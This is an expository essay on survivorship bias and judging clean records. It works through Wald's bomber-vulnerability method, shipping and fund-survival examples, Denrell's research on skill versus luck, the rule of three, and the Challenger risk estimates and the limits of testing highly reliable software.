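# Survivorship bias in judging the records of risk-takers and civilizations

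## Risky choices, surviving actors and missing failures

Survivorship bias is the error of treating those who passed a filter as typical of all who entered it. It matters a great deal when the filter is failure, because people who take large risks and lose tend to disappear from view. Their companies close, their ships sink, and nobody interviews them. Those who took the same risks and won remain visible, and their records make the risks look smaller than they were.

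Suppose two shipping companies work the same northern route. One keeps its fleet in port from November to March. The other sails all year, holds no spare capital, and has not lost a ship in ten years. It is now three times the size of its rival. The owner of the cautious company wonders whether the caution was a waste of money.

Winter on that route may be much safer than the owner believed. But perhaps a dozen other companies also sailed through the winter, and the owner has forgotten them because they failed in their second or fifth year. The successful company's ten-year record would look the same in either case, so the owner cannot find out which is true by studying that company more closely.

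### Diagoras and the pictures of the saved

The point is old. In *On the Nature of the Gods*, Cicero tells of Diagoras of Melos, a Greek who did not believe that the gods looked after anyone. Someone showed him the pictures that sailors had put up in thanks for escaping shipwreck, and asked how he explained so many people whom the gods had saved. Diagoras answered that the many more who had drowned had put up no pictures. *Wisdom from the Early Cynics, Diogenes 40* (2026) reprints ancient anecdotes in which Diogenes the Cynic makes much the same remark about the offerings at Samothrace, with a note that others credit it to Diagoras.

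Diagoras is certainly right that the drowned hang no pictures, and that is enough to undermine the argument for the gods. He also claims that the drowned outnumber the saved, but he gives no count and does not need one. Even if nine in ten of the sailors who prayed came home, their pictures would not be evidence that prayer helped, because there would be plenty of pictures whether it did or not. Finding out would have required a list of the sailors who prayed and a list of those who did not, both drawn up before anyone knew who would drown.

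His reply removes an argument that the gods intervene, but it does not show that they do nothing. Similarly, pointing out that the shipping company's failed imitators are invisible does not prove that the company was reckless.

### What Wald calculated

The most famous case of reasoning about missing failures comes from the Second World War. In the popular story, American commanders in 1943 want to put armour where their returning bombers have the most bullet holes. Abraham Wald, a mathematician in the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, tells them to armour the engines instead, because planes hit in the engines did not come back.

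In *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, Casselman looked for evidence of the story and found little. He had Wald's own memoranda and two vague passages in a memoir by W. Allen Wallis, a colleague of Wald's in the group, but neither passage mentions Wald. A postscript adds a later note in which Wallis confirms the core of the story, that the military leaned towards protecting the parts with the most hits and Wald saw that hits on the vulnerable parts would be scarce on planes that returned. Casselman cites no record of the scene with the commanders or of anyone taking Wald's advice. According to an article in Outlook India, however, the Royal Air Force armoured its planes as Wald advised, and losses then fell. The article also credits him with calculating that a cannon shell in the engine was the deadliest hit, followed by a hit to the cockpit. Wald did produce that ranking, but he used invented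 figures to show how his method worked.

The memoranda stayed unpublished until the Center for Naval Analyses, an American defence research organisation, reprinted them as Wald (1980), *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*. According to the Center's notice of the reprint, analysts had by then used the method on data from the Korean and Vietnam Wars.

Wald starts with the number of planes that went out, the number that came back, and the number of hits on each returning plane, all of which a commander would know. In his first example, 400 planes go out and 380 return. Of these, 320 have no hits, 32 have one, 20 have two, 4 have three, 2 have four and 2 have five. Anyone who looks only at the returning planes will count 102 hits, none of which brought down a plane.

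To get at the other 20 planes he needs assumptions. Enemy fire accounts for every loss. The sample is large enough for chance variation not to matter. And each hit carries the same risk, however many the plane has already taken. Let *q* be the chance of surviving one hit. Now imagine that the enemy had fired harmless dummy bullets. Some number of planes would have come home with exactly two hits. With real bullets only a fraction *q*² of them make it, and 20 did, so the original number must have been 20/*q*². The same reasoning works for every other number of hits. Added together, these groups must come to 80, since 400 planes went out and 320 came back untouched:

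32/*q* + 20/*q*² + 4/*q*³ + 2/*q*⁴ + 2/*q*⁵ = 80

The solution is *q* = 0.85, so each hit had about a 15% chance of downing the plane. Of the 20 missing planes, which nobody had inspected, about 12 fell to the first hit and 5 to the second.

The answer depends on the assumptions. If each hit weakens the plane, *q* varies from hit to hit. In another example, Wald assumes that each hit cuts the chance of surviving the next one by between 10% and 20%, and he can conclude only that the probability of a plane surviving its first hit is between 0.84 and 0.97.

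The legend comes from the part of Wald's work on where the hits fall. Here 359 of 400 planes return, with 202 hits among them, and the average chance of surviving a hit is again 0.85. Wald compares each part's share of those hits with its share of the plane's surface, which is the share of hits it should receive if enemy fire is spread evenly.

| Part of the plane | Share of surface | Share of hits on returning planes | Chance that a hit there downs the plane |
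|---|---|---|---|
| Engines | 27% | 19% | 39% |
| Fuselage | 35% | 39% | 5% |
| Fuel system | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Other parts | 23% | 27% | 2% |

For the engines, the chance of surviving a hit is 0.85 × 0.193/0.269, or 0.61. The popular rule of putting armour where there are fewest holes would wrongly select the fuel system, which has 31 holes against the engines' 39 only because it is small. A
part needs armour when it has fewer holes than expected for its size.

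Wald shows why estimating where hits should fall requires evidence other than the returning planes. Suppose a plane has two areas and every hole on the returning planes is in one of them. The enemy may never hit the other area, or every hit there may be fatal. The returning planes would look the same in either case, so inspecting them can't show which explanation is right. Wald suggested using the spread of the guns to work out where shots tend to land, or firing dummy bullets at a plane and recording the hits.

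Casselman's main point is right that Wald's achievement was a method of estimation, and a much more careful one than the anecdote suggests. Casselman also writes that Wald made no recommendations about what the military should do, which is slightly too strong, since Wald remarks in the last memorandum that such results can guide the placing of armour.

Wald knew that 400 planes had set out, while Diagoras did not know how many sailors had. The cautious shipowner is much closer to Diagoras's position, because he can name one successful company but has no idea how many tried.

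### Terms for judging a record

*Ruin* is a loss that permanently removes an actor from the population, as when an uninsured company loses its only ship and closes. *Hazard* is the chance of ruin or catastrophe in one period or trial, given survival so far. If 5 of every 100 companies still trading in November are gone by March, the hazard is 5% a winter.

*Exposure* is the number of periods or trials in which an actor faced the hazard. A shipping company that spent four of its ten winters in port has an exposure of six winters. A *clean record* is a history of exposure without a catastrophe, such as those six winters without a wreck. An actor can easily have a clean record and still face a *tail risk*, a small chance of a very large loss, because most short records do not include such a loss. A storm that sinks whole fleets once in fifty years on average will be missing from most ten-year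 logbooks.

The *selection rule* is how an actor came to be examined, especially whether someone picked it before or after its outcome was known. For example, a bank that opened a file on every shipping company when the company was founded picked them before their outcomes were known, while a journalist who profiles the most profitable company of the decade picked it afterward.

In probability theory, the *prior* and *posterior* are a hypothesis's probabilities before and after taking the evidence into account. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose the shipowner thinks the hazard of winter sailing is either 1% or 10% a winter, with a prior of 50% on each. A company has about a 90% chance of surviving ten winters if the hazard is 1%, and about a 35% chance if it is 10%. If the company survives, the likelihood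 ratio is therefore about 2.6 in favour of the lower hazard, which has a posterior of 72%.

That is a moderate shift for a record that feels impressive, and it is justified only if the owner came across the company in the right way.

### Three errors that look alike

People who warn against trusting a lucky risk-taker often have different mistakes in mind, and the remedies differ too.

Survivorship bias in the strict sense is a fault in the sample. Suppose a shipowner surveys every company that now sails in winter, finds that all of them are doing well, and concludes that winter sailing pays. The survey omits the companies that tried it and failed. Adding more surviving companies does not help, because they have all passed through the same filter. Leaving out the failures can even make the most reckless strategies look best for a while. To correct the bias, the owner needs a list of every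 company that started sailing in winter.

A short record can mislead even when no failures are missing from it. An owner might have followed the only three companies that ever tried a route in winter and seen each sail for five winters without loss. If the true risk of loss is 2% per company each winter, there is still about a 74% chance of no losses in those fifteen company-winters. The owner could badly underestimate the danger because a rare disaster has had few chances to happen. Wald treated this problem separately from that of the missing planes. In an example with 500 planes and 25 losses, he first corrects for the planes that did not return and then calculates how far chance could have thrown off the estimate. His 95% limits put the risk of losing a plane to a single hit between about 9% and 20%. Reducing this uncertainty requires more exposure or, where that would be too dangerous,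 another kind of evidence.

Outcome bias is the error of judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what was known when it was made. It can occur even when no failures are missing from the record and the odds are well known. Suppose a captain reads a forecast of a severe gale, sails anyway and arrives safely with a valuable cargo. If sailors agree that such a gale sinks one ship in five, the captain still took a one-in-five chance of drowning the crew. Outcome bias also leads people to blame the unlucky, as when an owner dismisses a captain who waited for fair weather and lost the ship to an uncharted rock. Psychologists have reproduced the effect in experiments, including with people who know the odds.

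All three errors can occur together. The cautious owner who envies the bold company may be overlooking the companies that failed, reading too much into ten winters, and treating a profit as proof of good judgement. Correcting one error does not correct the others. A register of every company that ever sailed would remove the survivorship bias, but it might still cover too few winters to include a fifty-year storm.

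### Would anyone have looked at a failure?

In most cases one question shows how far a record can be trusted: would this actor have been examined had it failed?

Return to the owner's calculation. If the owner had followed this company since its first winter, a wreck would have come to the owner's notice just as surely as a success, and the likelihood ratio of 2.6 stands. Now suppose that a hundred companies tried winter sailing and that the owner read a magazine profile of one that came through. With a hazard of 1%, about 90 of the hundred would still be trading after ten years. With a hazard of 10%, about 35 would. Either way the magazine has a survivor to write about and the owner reads the same article. The likelihood ratio is 1, and the owner should stay at 50%. (The number of survivors would be very informative, but one profile does not contain it.)

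If a failed company had half as good a chance of reaching the owner's attention as a surviving one, the ratio would drop from 2.6 to about 1.8, so the record would still be some evidence of safety. Selection can also favor failures, as when newspapers report wrecks and ignore safe arrivals. If a wreck were five times as likely to be noticed as a clean record, a clean record that did reach the owner's attention would be stronger evidence of safety than the plain calculation suggests, with a ratio of nearly 7. The right adjustment depends on the selection rule, so it is a mistake to discount every success automatically.

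The question is harder to apply when a failure would have left nobody to examine it. Humanity's own survival is the obvious example, and the dispute about the anthropic shadow is over whether the same correction applies there. For companies, captains and bombers, the difficulty is only practical, because somebody has to identify everyone who set out. The shipowner could start with the harbour register from ten years ago, which lists every company that sailed that first winter, including those nobody in the port remembers.

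## How elimination makes reckless strategies look safe

Suppose the harbour register lists *N* companies, and each has the same probability *h* of being eliminated in each period. Each period leaves about a fraction 1−*h* of the remaining companies, so about *N*(1−*h*)ⁿ are left after *n* periods. If enough companies start, some will survive almost any hazard. At a hazard of 50% per period, about one of 1,000 companies survives ten periods, and that company has a clean record.

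This example adds a reward for taking risks. A thousand reckless actors each have a 10% chance of ruin per period and grow by 15% in each period they survive. A thousand cautious actors each have a 1% chance of ruin per period and grow by 5% in each period they survive. All start at size 1, and a ruined actor counts as zero.

| After 20 periods | Reckless | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors out of 1,000 | 122 | 818 |
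| Size of each survivor | 16.4 | 2.65 |
| Average size over all 1,000 starters | 1.99 | 2.17 |

Of the original 1,000 reckless actors, 878 are gone, and more than half had failed by the seventh period. The remaining 122 are the largest of the 940 survivors. They make up 13% of the survivors and hold 48% of what the survivors own. None of them has ever had a catastrophe, so someone who studied only their histories would conclude that boldness multiplies a stake by 16 and carries no risk.

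Cautious actors did better on average when everyone who started is counted. A reckless actor's expected size grows by a factor of 0.90 × 1.15, or 1.035, each period, and a cautious actor's by 0.99 × 1.05, or 1.0395. Over twenty periods, these factors produce the averages of 1.99 and 2.17.

The ranking of the two averages depends on the figures chosen. If the reckless grew by 16% a period, their average would be 2.37, the higher of the two, although about seven in eight would still be ruined. The leaders would look much the same, each with a clean record and 19-fold growth instead of 16-fold, so studying them cannot show whether the gamble was a good one. An average is also a poor guide for an owner with one company, who ends up with either 16.4 or nothing.

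The model also assumes that actors fail independently of one another. If a single storm could ruin every reckless company, and had a 10% chance of striking in each period, there would be a 12% chance that all thousand were still trading after twenty periods. In that case, even a complete register would contain no reckless failures.

### Picking an actor before or after its outcome

That example took the hazards as known, but an observer usually has to infer them.

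Under the shipowner's two hypotheses, a strategy's hazard is either 1% or 10% a period, with even odds. If the observer picks one actor at the start, the likelihood ratio in favour of the lower hazard is 2.6 after the actor survives ten periods and 6.7 after it survives twenty.

Now suppose that five actors tried the strategy, and the observer learns only that at least one of them survived. The chance that a given actor fails at some point is 1−(1−*h*)ⁿ. The chance that all *N* fail is that number to the power *N*, so the chance that at least one survives is

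1 − (1 − (1−*h*)ⁿ)^*N*

With five actors and twenty periods, the chance that at least one actor survives is nearly 100% at the lower hazard and 48% at the higher one. The ratio between these chances drops to 2.1 to 1.

| Actors who tried | At least one survives, 1% hazard | At least one survives, 10% hazard | Likelihood ratio | Posterior for the 1% hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 12% | 6.7 | 87% |
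| 5 | nearly 100% | 48% | 2.1 | 68% |
| 20 | nearly 100% | 93% | 1.08 | 52% |
| Very many | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | close to 1 | close to 50% |

With twenty entrants, at least one is almost as likely to survive if the strategy is dangerous as if it is safe, so a survivor's record of twenty periods without disaster gives the observer very little evidence that the strategy is safe.

The observer loses so much because someone who knows only that at least one of the five survived doesn't know what happened to the others. If the observer learned that exactly one survived, the evidence would favour the higher hazard by about 80 to 1.

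Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, draws the same contrast with people instead of companies. A man called David seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet and notes that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. He has learned little or nothing about the diet, because anyone who is 100 has avoided a fatal heart attack, and he would presumably have found ten such people even if the diet were quite unhealthy. In the other version, he picks ten people at random while they are young, and all ten live to 100. That would be good evidence for the diet, even if the ten people and their medical histories were the same as in the first version.

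### Risky practices that do not improve performance

The reckless actors in the model grew faster while they lasted. Denrell (2003), in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, argues that a risky practice can look good even without that advantage. Organisations that learn from others learn mostly from survivors. Among survivors, a risky practice can seem to improve performance even if it has no relation to performance in the full population.

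Suppose a hundred companies each put all their money into one product, and half of them gain 20% while the other half lose 20%. Another hundred spread their money and break even. Both groups have an average return of zero. But if any company that loses more than 10% has to close, an observer who arrives afterwards will find fifty concentrated companies that gained 20% and a hundred diversified ones that gained nothing, and may well advise everyone to concentrate.

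Denrell concludes that managers who watch existing companies will tend to rate concentrated investment above diversified investment, and unreliable and uninformed practices above reliable and informed ones. Business books and the business press add to this bias by focusing on successful companies, so failures are scarce even among recorded examples.

Krakovsky (2004), in an article for Stanford's business school, tells how Denrell came to the idea. At a seminar on people who had founded several companies, the speaker said that these founders were unusually persistent and could win support for projects that most people doubted. Denrell thought that failing spectacularly would take the same qualities, since a bad project does the most damage when its founder refuses to give up and keeps persuading others to pay for it. He makes a similar point about the advice to stick to a single core business.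 Popular authors can list many successful companies that did so, but Kodak and Xerox also focused on their core business.

Like Diagoras's reply, this removes one argument for persistence or focus but does not show that either is useless. According to Krakovsky, Denrell concedes that considering missing failures will not by itself reveal what makes companies succeed.

### Measuring the bias in investment funds

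Finance is a good place to measure the effect because some databases include funds that no longer exist. In *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues (2002) used monthly returns from 1962 to 1995 for 2,071 American mutual funds, which pool savers' money to buy shares. By the end of 1995, 725 of them had disappeared.

Carhart and colleagues took every sample a researcher could have drawn from those years by including only funds still in business on the final date, and compared each with the complete list. Leaving out the dead funds raised the average return by only 0.07 percentage points in one-year samples, but by 0.37 points a year in five-year samples and about 1 point a year in samples longer than fifteen years. Over twenty years, an extra point a year compounds to about 22%.

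Survivorship bias grows with the length of the sample because funds tend to close after several poor years, not after one. A fund that survives a one-year sample may still have had a bad year, but most of the returns of a fund that survives twenty years come from stretches good enough to keep it open. The bias eventually levels off, but until then it gets worse with a longer history, which ought to be more reliable.

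An effect of 1 point a year is large given that most of these funds ended without a collapse. Of the 725, 417 merged with another fund and 258 went into liquidation. The true effect may be somewhat higher, since the database has no returns for 53 of the vanished funds. Aggressive growth funds disappeared fastest, at 4.5% a year, compared with 2.9% for long-term growth funds.

Beyond the average, investors usually want to know whether last year's winners will win again. By the early 1990s, evidence had accumulated that they would. Brown, Goetzmann and colleagues (1992) showed in *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies* that funds missing from the data could produce the same pattern even if all managers were equally skilled.

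Suppose every fund has an expected return of 5% a year. Steady funds earn exactly that. Volatile funds either gain 25% or lose 15%, with equal chances, and close after a losing year. After two years, a quarter of the volatile funds are left, and all of them have beaten the steady funds both years. They look like consistent winners, but only luck separates them from the volatile funds that closed. Brown and colleagues gave numerical examples in which an effect of this kind was strong enough to account for the evidence that past returns predict future ones.

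The result depends heavily on the rule that determines which funds close. If a volatile fund closes only after two losing years in a row, the survivors that lost in the first year must all have gained in the second, while those that gained in the first year had an even chance of losing in the second. Performance therefore appears to reverse. Carpenter and Lynch (1999), in *Survivorship Bias and Attrition Effects in Measures of Performance Persistence*, simulated standard tests of fund performance under both kinds of rule. When survival depended on a single period, the false persistence was never as large as the persistence found in empirical studies of the time. When it depended on several periods, the tests showed false reversals.

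The real funds fit the second pattern better. Carhart and colleagues ranked funds each year by past performance and followed them for the next year, keeping each closing fund in the averages until it disappeared. Past winners did better the next year, and leaving out the dead funds made this tendency look weaker. Elimination therefore does not explain the winning streaks in these data, though Brown and colleagues were right that it can produce them.

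### Stock markets that closed

Entire stock markets can disappear as well. Brown, Goetzmann and Ross (1995), in *Survival*, worked out how this would bias estimates of the return on shares. In their model, a market's price drifts at random around a trend, and the market disappears permanently if the price ever hits a floor. The markets that avoid the floor have a higher average past return than anyone should have expected at the start, and a higher floor makes this bias larger. Survivors also show a false relationship between return and risk, for much the same reason as Denrell's companies.

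Goetzmann recalls in *Stock Markets, Behavior, and the Limits of History*, a review for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), that this result led to a conjecture about why shares had paid so much more than safer investments. Economists had long struggled to explain the gap, but they were mostly using American data, and the American market was perhaps one of the winners.

In *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century*, Jorion and Goetzmann (1999) tested this idea with share price indices for 39 countries, some going back to the 1920s. They included markets that war or political upheaval had interrupted or ended. Between 1921 and 1996, American share prices rose by 4.3% a year after inflation, more than in any other country. The median for the other countries was 0.8%. Leaving dividends aside, an investment would grow to about 23.5 times its original value over 75 years at the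 American rate, and 1.8 times at the median rate.

An investor in 1921 could not have known which country's stock market would perform best. An economist who uses the American record to estimate what shares earn in general has picked the market after seeing the outcome, as David picked his centenarians.

To include failed markets, researchers must estimate how much they lost, and the records are worst where the losses were greatest. When a market closed permanently, Jorion and Goetzmann assumed that shareholders lost 75% in its final month. For some markets that closed and later reopened, such as Germany's, they worked out the total fall and spread it over the period of closure. Białkowski and Ronn (2014), in *Financial Markets in the Face of the Apocalypse*, think this greatly understates the losses. They set the value of a share to zero when its owner has lost property and civil rights,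 as in Germany after 1933 or France after the armistice of 1940, arguing that it is then worth nothing to that owner. They present this as an upper bound on the loss, which seems right, since some owners did keep their holdings.

NBER's *A Century of Global Stock Markets* (1997), a summary of an earlier version of the 39-country study, gives some idea of how much the missing markets affect a world average. An index that followed each market only since its last interruption returned 5.35% a year, about 0.6 points more than the 4.74% from an index that also included failed markets and assumed that each lost half its value. In the same version of the study, the United States beat the median country by more than 3 points. Generalising from the most successful market therefore overstates returns much more than leaving failed markets out of a world index does.

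### Why the top performer may not be the most skilled

Even when no failures are missing from the record, there is another reason to be careful when judging top performers. Denrell and Liu (2012), in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, argue that the best performers can be less skilled, on average, than the group just below them. They attribute this to processes in which success breeds success, as when a company with a good first year attracts the customers and capital that give it a good second year. In Denrell's short account, an extreme result indicates that this process was strong, not that the performer was exceptional.

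Suppose 4,000 companies are each scored on how many years out of ten they succeed. Half work in steady trades, where each year's result is independent of the others. In any year, a skilled company has an 80% chance of success and an unskilled one has a 40% chance. The other half work in snowball trades, where the first-year odds are the same but the first year's result repeats in the other nine. Each kind of trade has 1,000 skilled and 1,000 unskilled companies.

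About 1,307 companies score ten out of ten, and 69% of them are skilled. Only 107 come from the steady trades, and nearly all of those are skilled. The other 1,200 come from the snowball trades, and 400 of those are unskilled companies that had one good year at the right time. A score of nine is possible only in a steady trade, and more than 99% of the companies with that score are skilled, so anyone hiring advisers from this population should prefer companies that scored nine to those that scored ten.

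This reversal happens only when luck builds up much more for some companies than for others and the observer cannot tell which are which. A perfect score is then mainly evidence of the kind of trade a company is in. If all the companies worked in steady trades, or all in snowball trades, a higher score would always mean a higher chance of skill.

Denrell and Fang (2010) show in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that correctly predicting an extreme event, such as a huge commercial hit, can be a sign of poor judgement. A forecaster who always predicts a hit will be right about every hit and wrong about nearly everything else.

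### Separating skill from luck

A defender of successful risk-takers can reply that they may have survived because they were better than those who failed. Perhaps the bold shipping company had unusually good captains and the failed companies did not.

The reply is partly right. In the example of 2,000 actors, the cautious were half of those who started but are 87% of those who survived, so a randomly chosen survivor is probably cautious. This is consistent with the earlier calculation about five actors, in which the observer was estimating a single unknown hazard that all five shared. Here the observer knows both hazards and how many actors started with each, and survival is good evidence about which group an actor belongs to, even if the actor was picked after the outcome. But the observer can use that evidence only if somebody counted the actors who started. And the reply is wrong about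 the actors people most want to imitate, because the 122 largest survivors are all reckless.

More selection is not always better, even when selection favours skill. In *When More Selection Is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) simulated an industry of 50 companies. Half have high skill, worth 1 point of performance, and half have low skill, worth 0. Each company's performance is its skill plus a random luck term that stays fixed for life. In every period, new companies replace the worst-performing 10%.

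When luck follows a bell curve, the share of highly skilled companies among the survivors keeps rising. When luck comes from a long-tailed distribution, in which enormous values are rare but not negligible, the share rises at first and then falls back towards 50%. As a result, companies that have lasted 100 periods are less likely to be skilled than those that have lasted 20.

This is because lasting 100 periods requires an extreme score. With bell-curve luck (standard deviation 1), a skilled company is about 3 times as likely as an unskilled one to score above 1 and about 17 times as likely to score above 3, so one point of skill matters more as the threshold rises. With the long-tailed luck in the simulation, the skilled company is twice as likely to score above 1, but only 1.4 times as likely to score above 3 and 1.03 times as likely to score above 30. A company that scores above 30 must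 have had so much luck that one point of skill made little difference.

When Denrell and colleagues had companies draw new luck in every period, the decline disappeared. The share of skilled companies rose throughout, even with the long tail, because each period was a separate test. How much a long record shows about skill therefore depends on whether it contains many independent tests or one lucky start with lasting effects. A shipping company that has survived twenty winters on the profits of one extraordinary cargo has passed fewer tests than its age suggests.

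Several kinds of data help to separate skill from luck. The most basic is a list of starters, like the harbour register. *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance* (Elton, Gruber and Blake, 1996) followed the funds that existed at the end of 1976 and worked out what investors received when a fund merged, so funds that did badly were still counted.

It also helps to know what risks the actors took. Carhart and colleagues found that winning funds tended to keep winning, but that most of this pattern was explained by the kinds of shares the funds held, such as shares of small companies or shares that had recently risen. The winners' advantage was real, but most of it was not evidence of a special talent for picking shares.

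The most direct test is to choose the leaders now and see what happens to them next. If the observer follows the 122 reckless survivors for one more period, about 12 will fail, compared with about one if they were as safe as the cautious actors. This one period reveals the difference that twenty periods of clean records concealed, because this time the observer chose the actors before knowing who would fail. The test works quickly only because there are 122 leaders to follow. A single leader facing the same 10% hazard would take ten periods on average to fail.

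## What a single actor's clean record can show

A clean record is usually weaker evidence of a low hazard than people expect, even when an observer picks one actor in advance and is certain to hear of any catastrophe. There is a simple way to measure how weak it is.

### The rule of three

Let *h* be the hazard in each trial, and assume that it never changes and that the trials are independent. The chance of *n* clean trials is then (1−*h*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually draw the line at the hazard that would have given a clean record only a 5% chance, and call it the 95% upper bound:

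(1−*h*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *h* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1−*h*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small hazards, ln(1−*h*) is close to −*h*, so the bound is about 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who have had more than 30 cases. After 100 operations without a death, a surgeon can rule out a death rate above about 3%, but not a rate of 2%.

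| Clean trials | Exact 95% bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | no use |
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 24 | 11.7% | 12.5% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.30% |

People can easily mistake the bound, which is the highest hazard the record does not rule out, for an estimate of the hazard itself. Suppose an old operation has killed 20 patients in 1,000, and a new one has killed none in 50. Someone who compares the old rate of 2% with the new bound of 6% will keep the old operation, although nothing in the figures suggests that the new one is worse. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against mixing methods in this way, and adds that the pessimism compounds when people combine several bounds. If a machine with ten parts runs 100 times without trouble, each part has a bound of 3%. Adding these gives 30% for the whole machine, but the machine's own 100 clean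 runs give a bound of 3%.

### The Space Shuttle before Challenger

NASA launched the Space Shuttle 24 times between April 1981 and January 1986 without losing a crew. On the next flight, Challenger broke apart and all seven people aboard died. The public had followed the programme since its first launch, so nobody had picked it for its success. Even so, 24 flights without a loss could rule out, with 95% confidence, only a risk above about 11.7% per flight, or roughly one loss in every eight or nine flights.

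In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Rogers Commission's report on the Challenger accident, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing the vehicle on a flight at around 1 in 100, while managers put it at around 1 in 100,000. The managers' figure implied that NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose one.

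The flights could hardly have settled this. The chance of 24 clean flights was 79% if the engineers were right and nearly 100% if the managers were right, a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3 in the managers' favour.

Feynman drew on other evidence, including nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, of which 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. He thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature design, and that great care might bring the figure below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach. The Shuttle used two such rockets, which doubled the risk. Its main engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running. All but three of those failures came in the first half of that time, so the engines were improving. Feynman guessed that there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds, which works out at 1 in 500 per engine per mission. Within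 the programme, estimates of the engine risk ranged from 1 in 300, by engineers at NASA's Marshall centre, to 1 in 100,000, by managers.

NASA officials objected that the rocket figures came from unmanned flights. Feynman pointed out that they rejected this history of failures but still appealed to the historical success of manned flight.

Feynman compared NASA managers' reliance on earlier flights to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot doesn't make the next one safer. Taken literally, the comparison is a little unfair to the managers. A roulette player already knows the odds and so learns nothing about them from surviving, while the Shuttle's hazard was unknown and each clean flight gave some evidence about it. Twenty-four survivals would be good evidence against a one-in-six hazard per flight, since at that rate they would have only about a 1% chance of happening. But nobody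 at NASA was responding to a claim that the hazard was one in six. Feynman also objected that officials had accepted damaged seals because earlier flights had survived them, which is a problem of near misses.

### How much depends on the prior

Calculating the probability that the hazard is low requires a prior, which the 95% bound does not include. For a hazard, statisticians often choose a Beta distribution, whose parameters α and β work roughly like counts of earlier failures and successes. The mean of the prior is α/(α+β). Each clean trial adds 1 to β, so after *n* clean trials the mean is α/(α+β+*n*).

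Here are four priors for the Shuttle. The first two are standard attempts to assume nothing. The third is a guess based on Feynman's figure of 1 in 50 for mature rockets, weighted as if it were evidence from 100 flights. The fourth represents the managers' view.

| Prior | Mean hazard before | Mean hazard after 24 clean flights | 95% chance that the hazard is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat (α = 1, β = 1) | 50% | 3.8% | 11.3% |
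| Jeffreys (α = ½, β = ½) | 50% | 2.0% | 7.6% |
| Mature rockets (α = 2, β = 98) | 2% | 1.6% | 3.8% |
| Managers (α = 1, β = 99,999) | 0.001% | 0.001% | 0.003% |

The managers' estimate barely moves, because 24 flights add very little to the 100,000 that their prior assumes. An estimate that starts from the record of other rockets doesn't change much either. The estimates in the first two rows change a great deal, but their mean hazards differ by nearly a factor of two, although both priors are supposed to be neutral.

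*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* uses this disagreement to argue that an analyst should put everything known about the hazard into the prior and report the full posterior, because a deliberately cautious bound may backfire when somebody uses it in a later calculation or decision. That seems right for the Shuttle, where a large body of rocket data existed, but the managers would have said they were using their information too.

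Challenger's loss was far more informative than all the flights before it, because it was 1,000 times more probable on the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 than on the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000. Together with the 24 clean flights, it favoured the engineers' figure by nearly 800 to 1. By the time NASA retired the Shuttle in 2011, it had flown 135 missions and lost two vehicles, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia, a rate of about 1 in 68. The chance of losing two or more vehicles in 135 flights is about 39% on the engineers' figure and about one in a million on the managers'.

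### Hazards too small to test

By the rule of three, the managers would have needed about 300,000 clean flights to prove their figure by flying. At one launch a day, that would have taken more than 800 years.

Designers of aircraft software commonly have to meet a much stricter standard of at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flights or flight hours. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a program would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or about 1.14 million years, before its first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut the wait to 114 years.

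The testing time depends on the number of trials needed, so it is shorter for a program that receives few inputs in service and can be tested quickly. If the program receives one input a day and a computer can test an input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's figure falls to about 16 months. Testing a flight control system would not be shortened in this way, because it receives ten or more inputs a second.

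Engineers could instead extrapolate. A program usually fails less often as they find and fix its bugs, and they can fit a trend to the improvement. Butler and Finelli did this with data from six experimental programs. For one program, the trend reached the required level once engineers had removed 23 bugs, but the last of those bugs would appear so rarely that finding it would take an expected 340,000 years.

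Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But people make similar mistakes, so the failures may not be independent. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. For very reliable programs, shared failures could be too rare to appear in any practical test and still common enough to exceed the one-in-a-billion limit.

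Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion with a Bayesian argument. If the prior is flat over all possible failure rates, a system that has run for some time without failing has an even chance of running that long again. The flat prior for the Shuttle gives much the same answer, a 51% chance of another 24 clean flights. That prior is unrealistic, so they also ask what an observer would need to believe before a test of 1,000 clean hours to conclude afterward that the system has an even chance of lasting a million. In one of their examples, the observer must already believe there is a 46% chance that it will last a million hours, and the test raises this only to 50%.

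Both papers concern what testing can establish. A program may well be that reliable, and good engineering makes it more likely, but nobody could confirm it without a vast amount of use. Littlewood and Strigini therefore suggest designing the surrounding system so that safety does not depend on such reliability. They cite British nuclear guidelines under which nobody may assume that safety software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant needs other protection as well.

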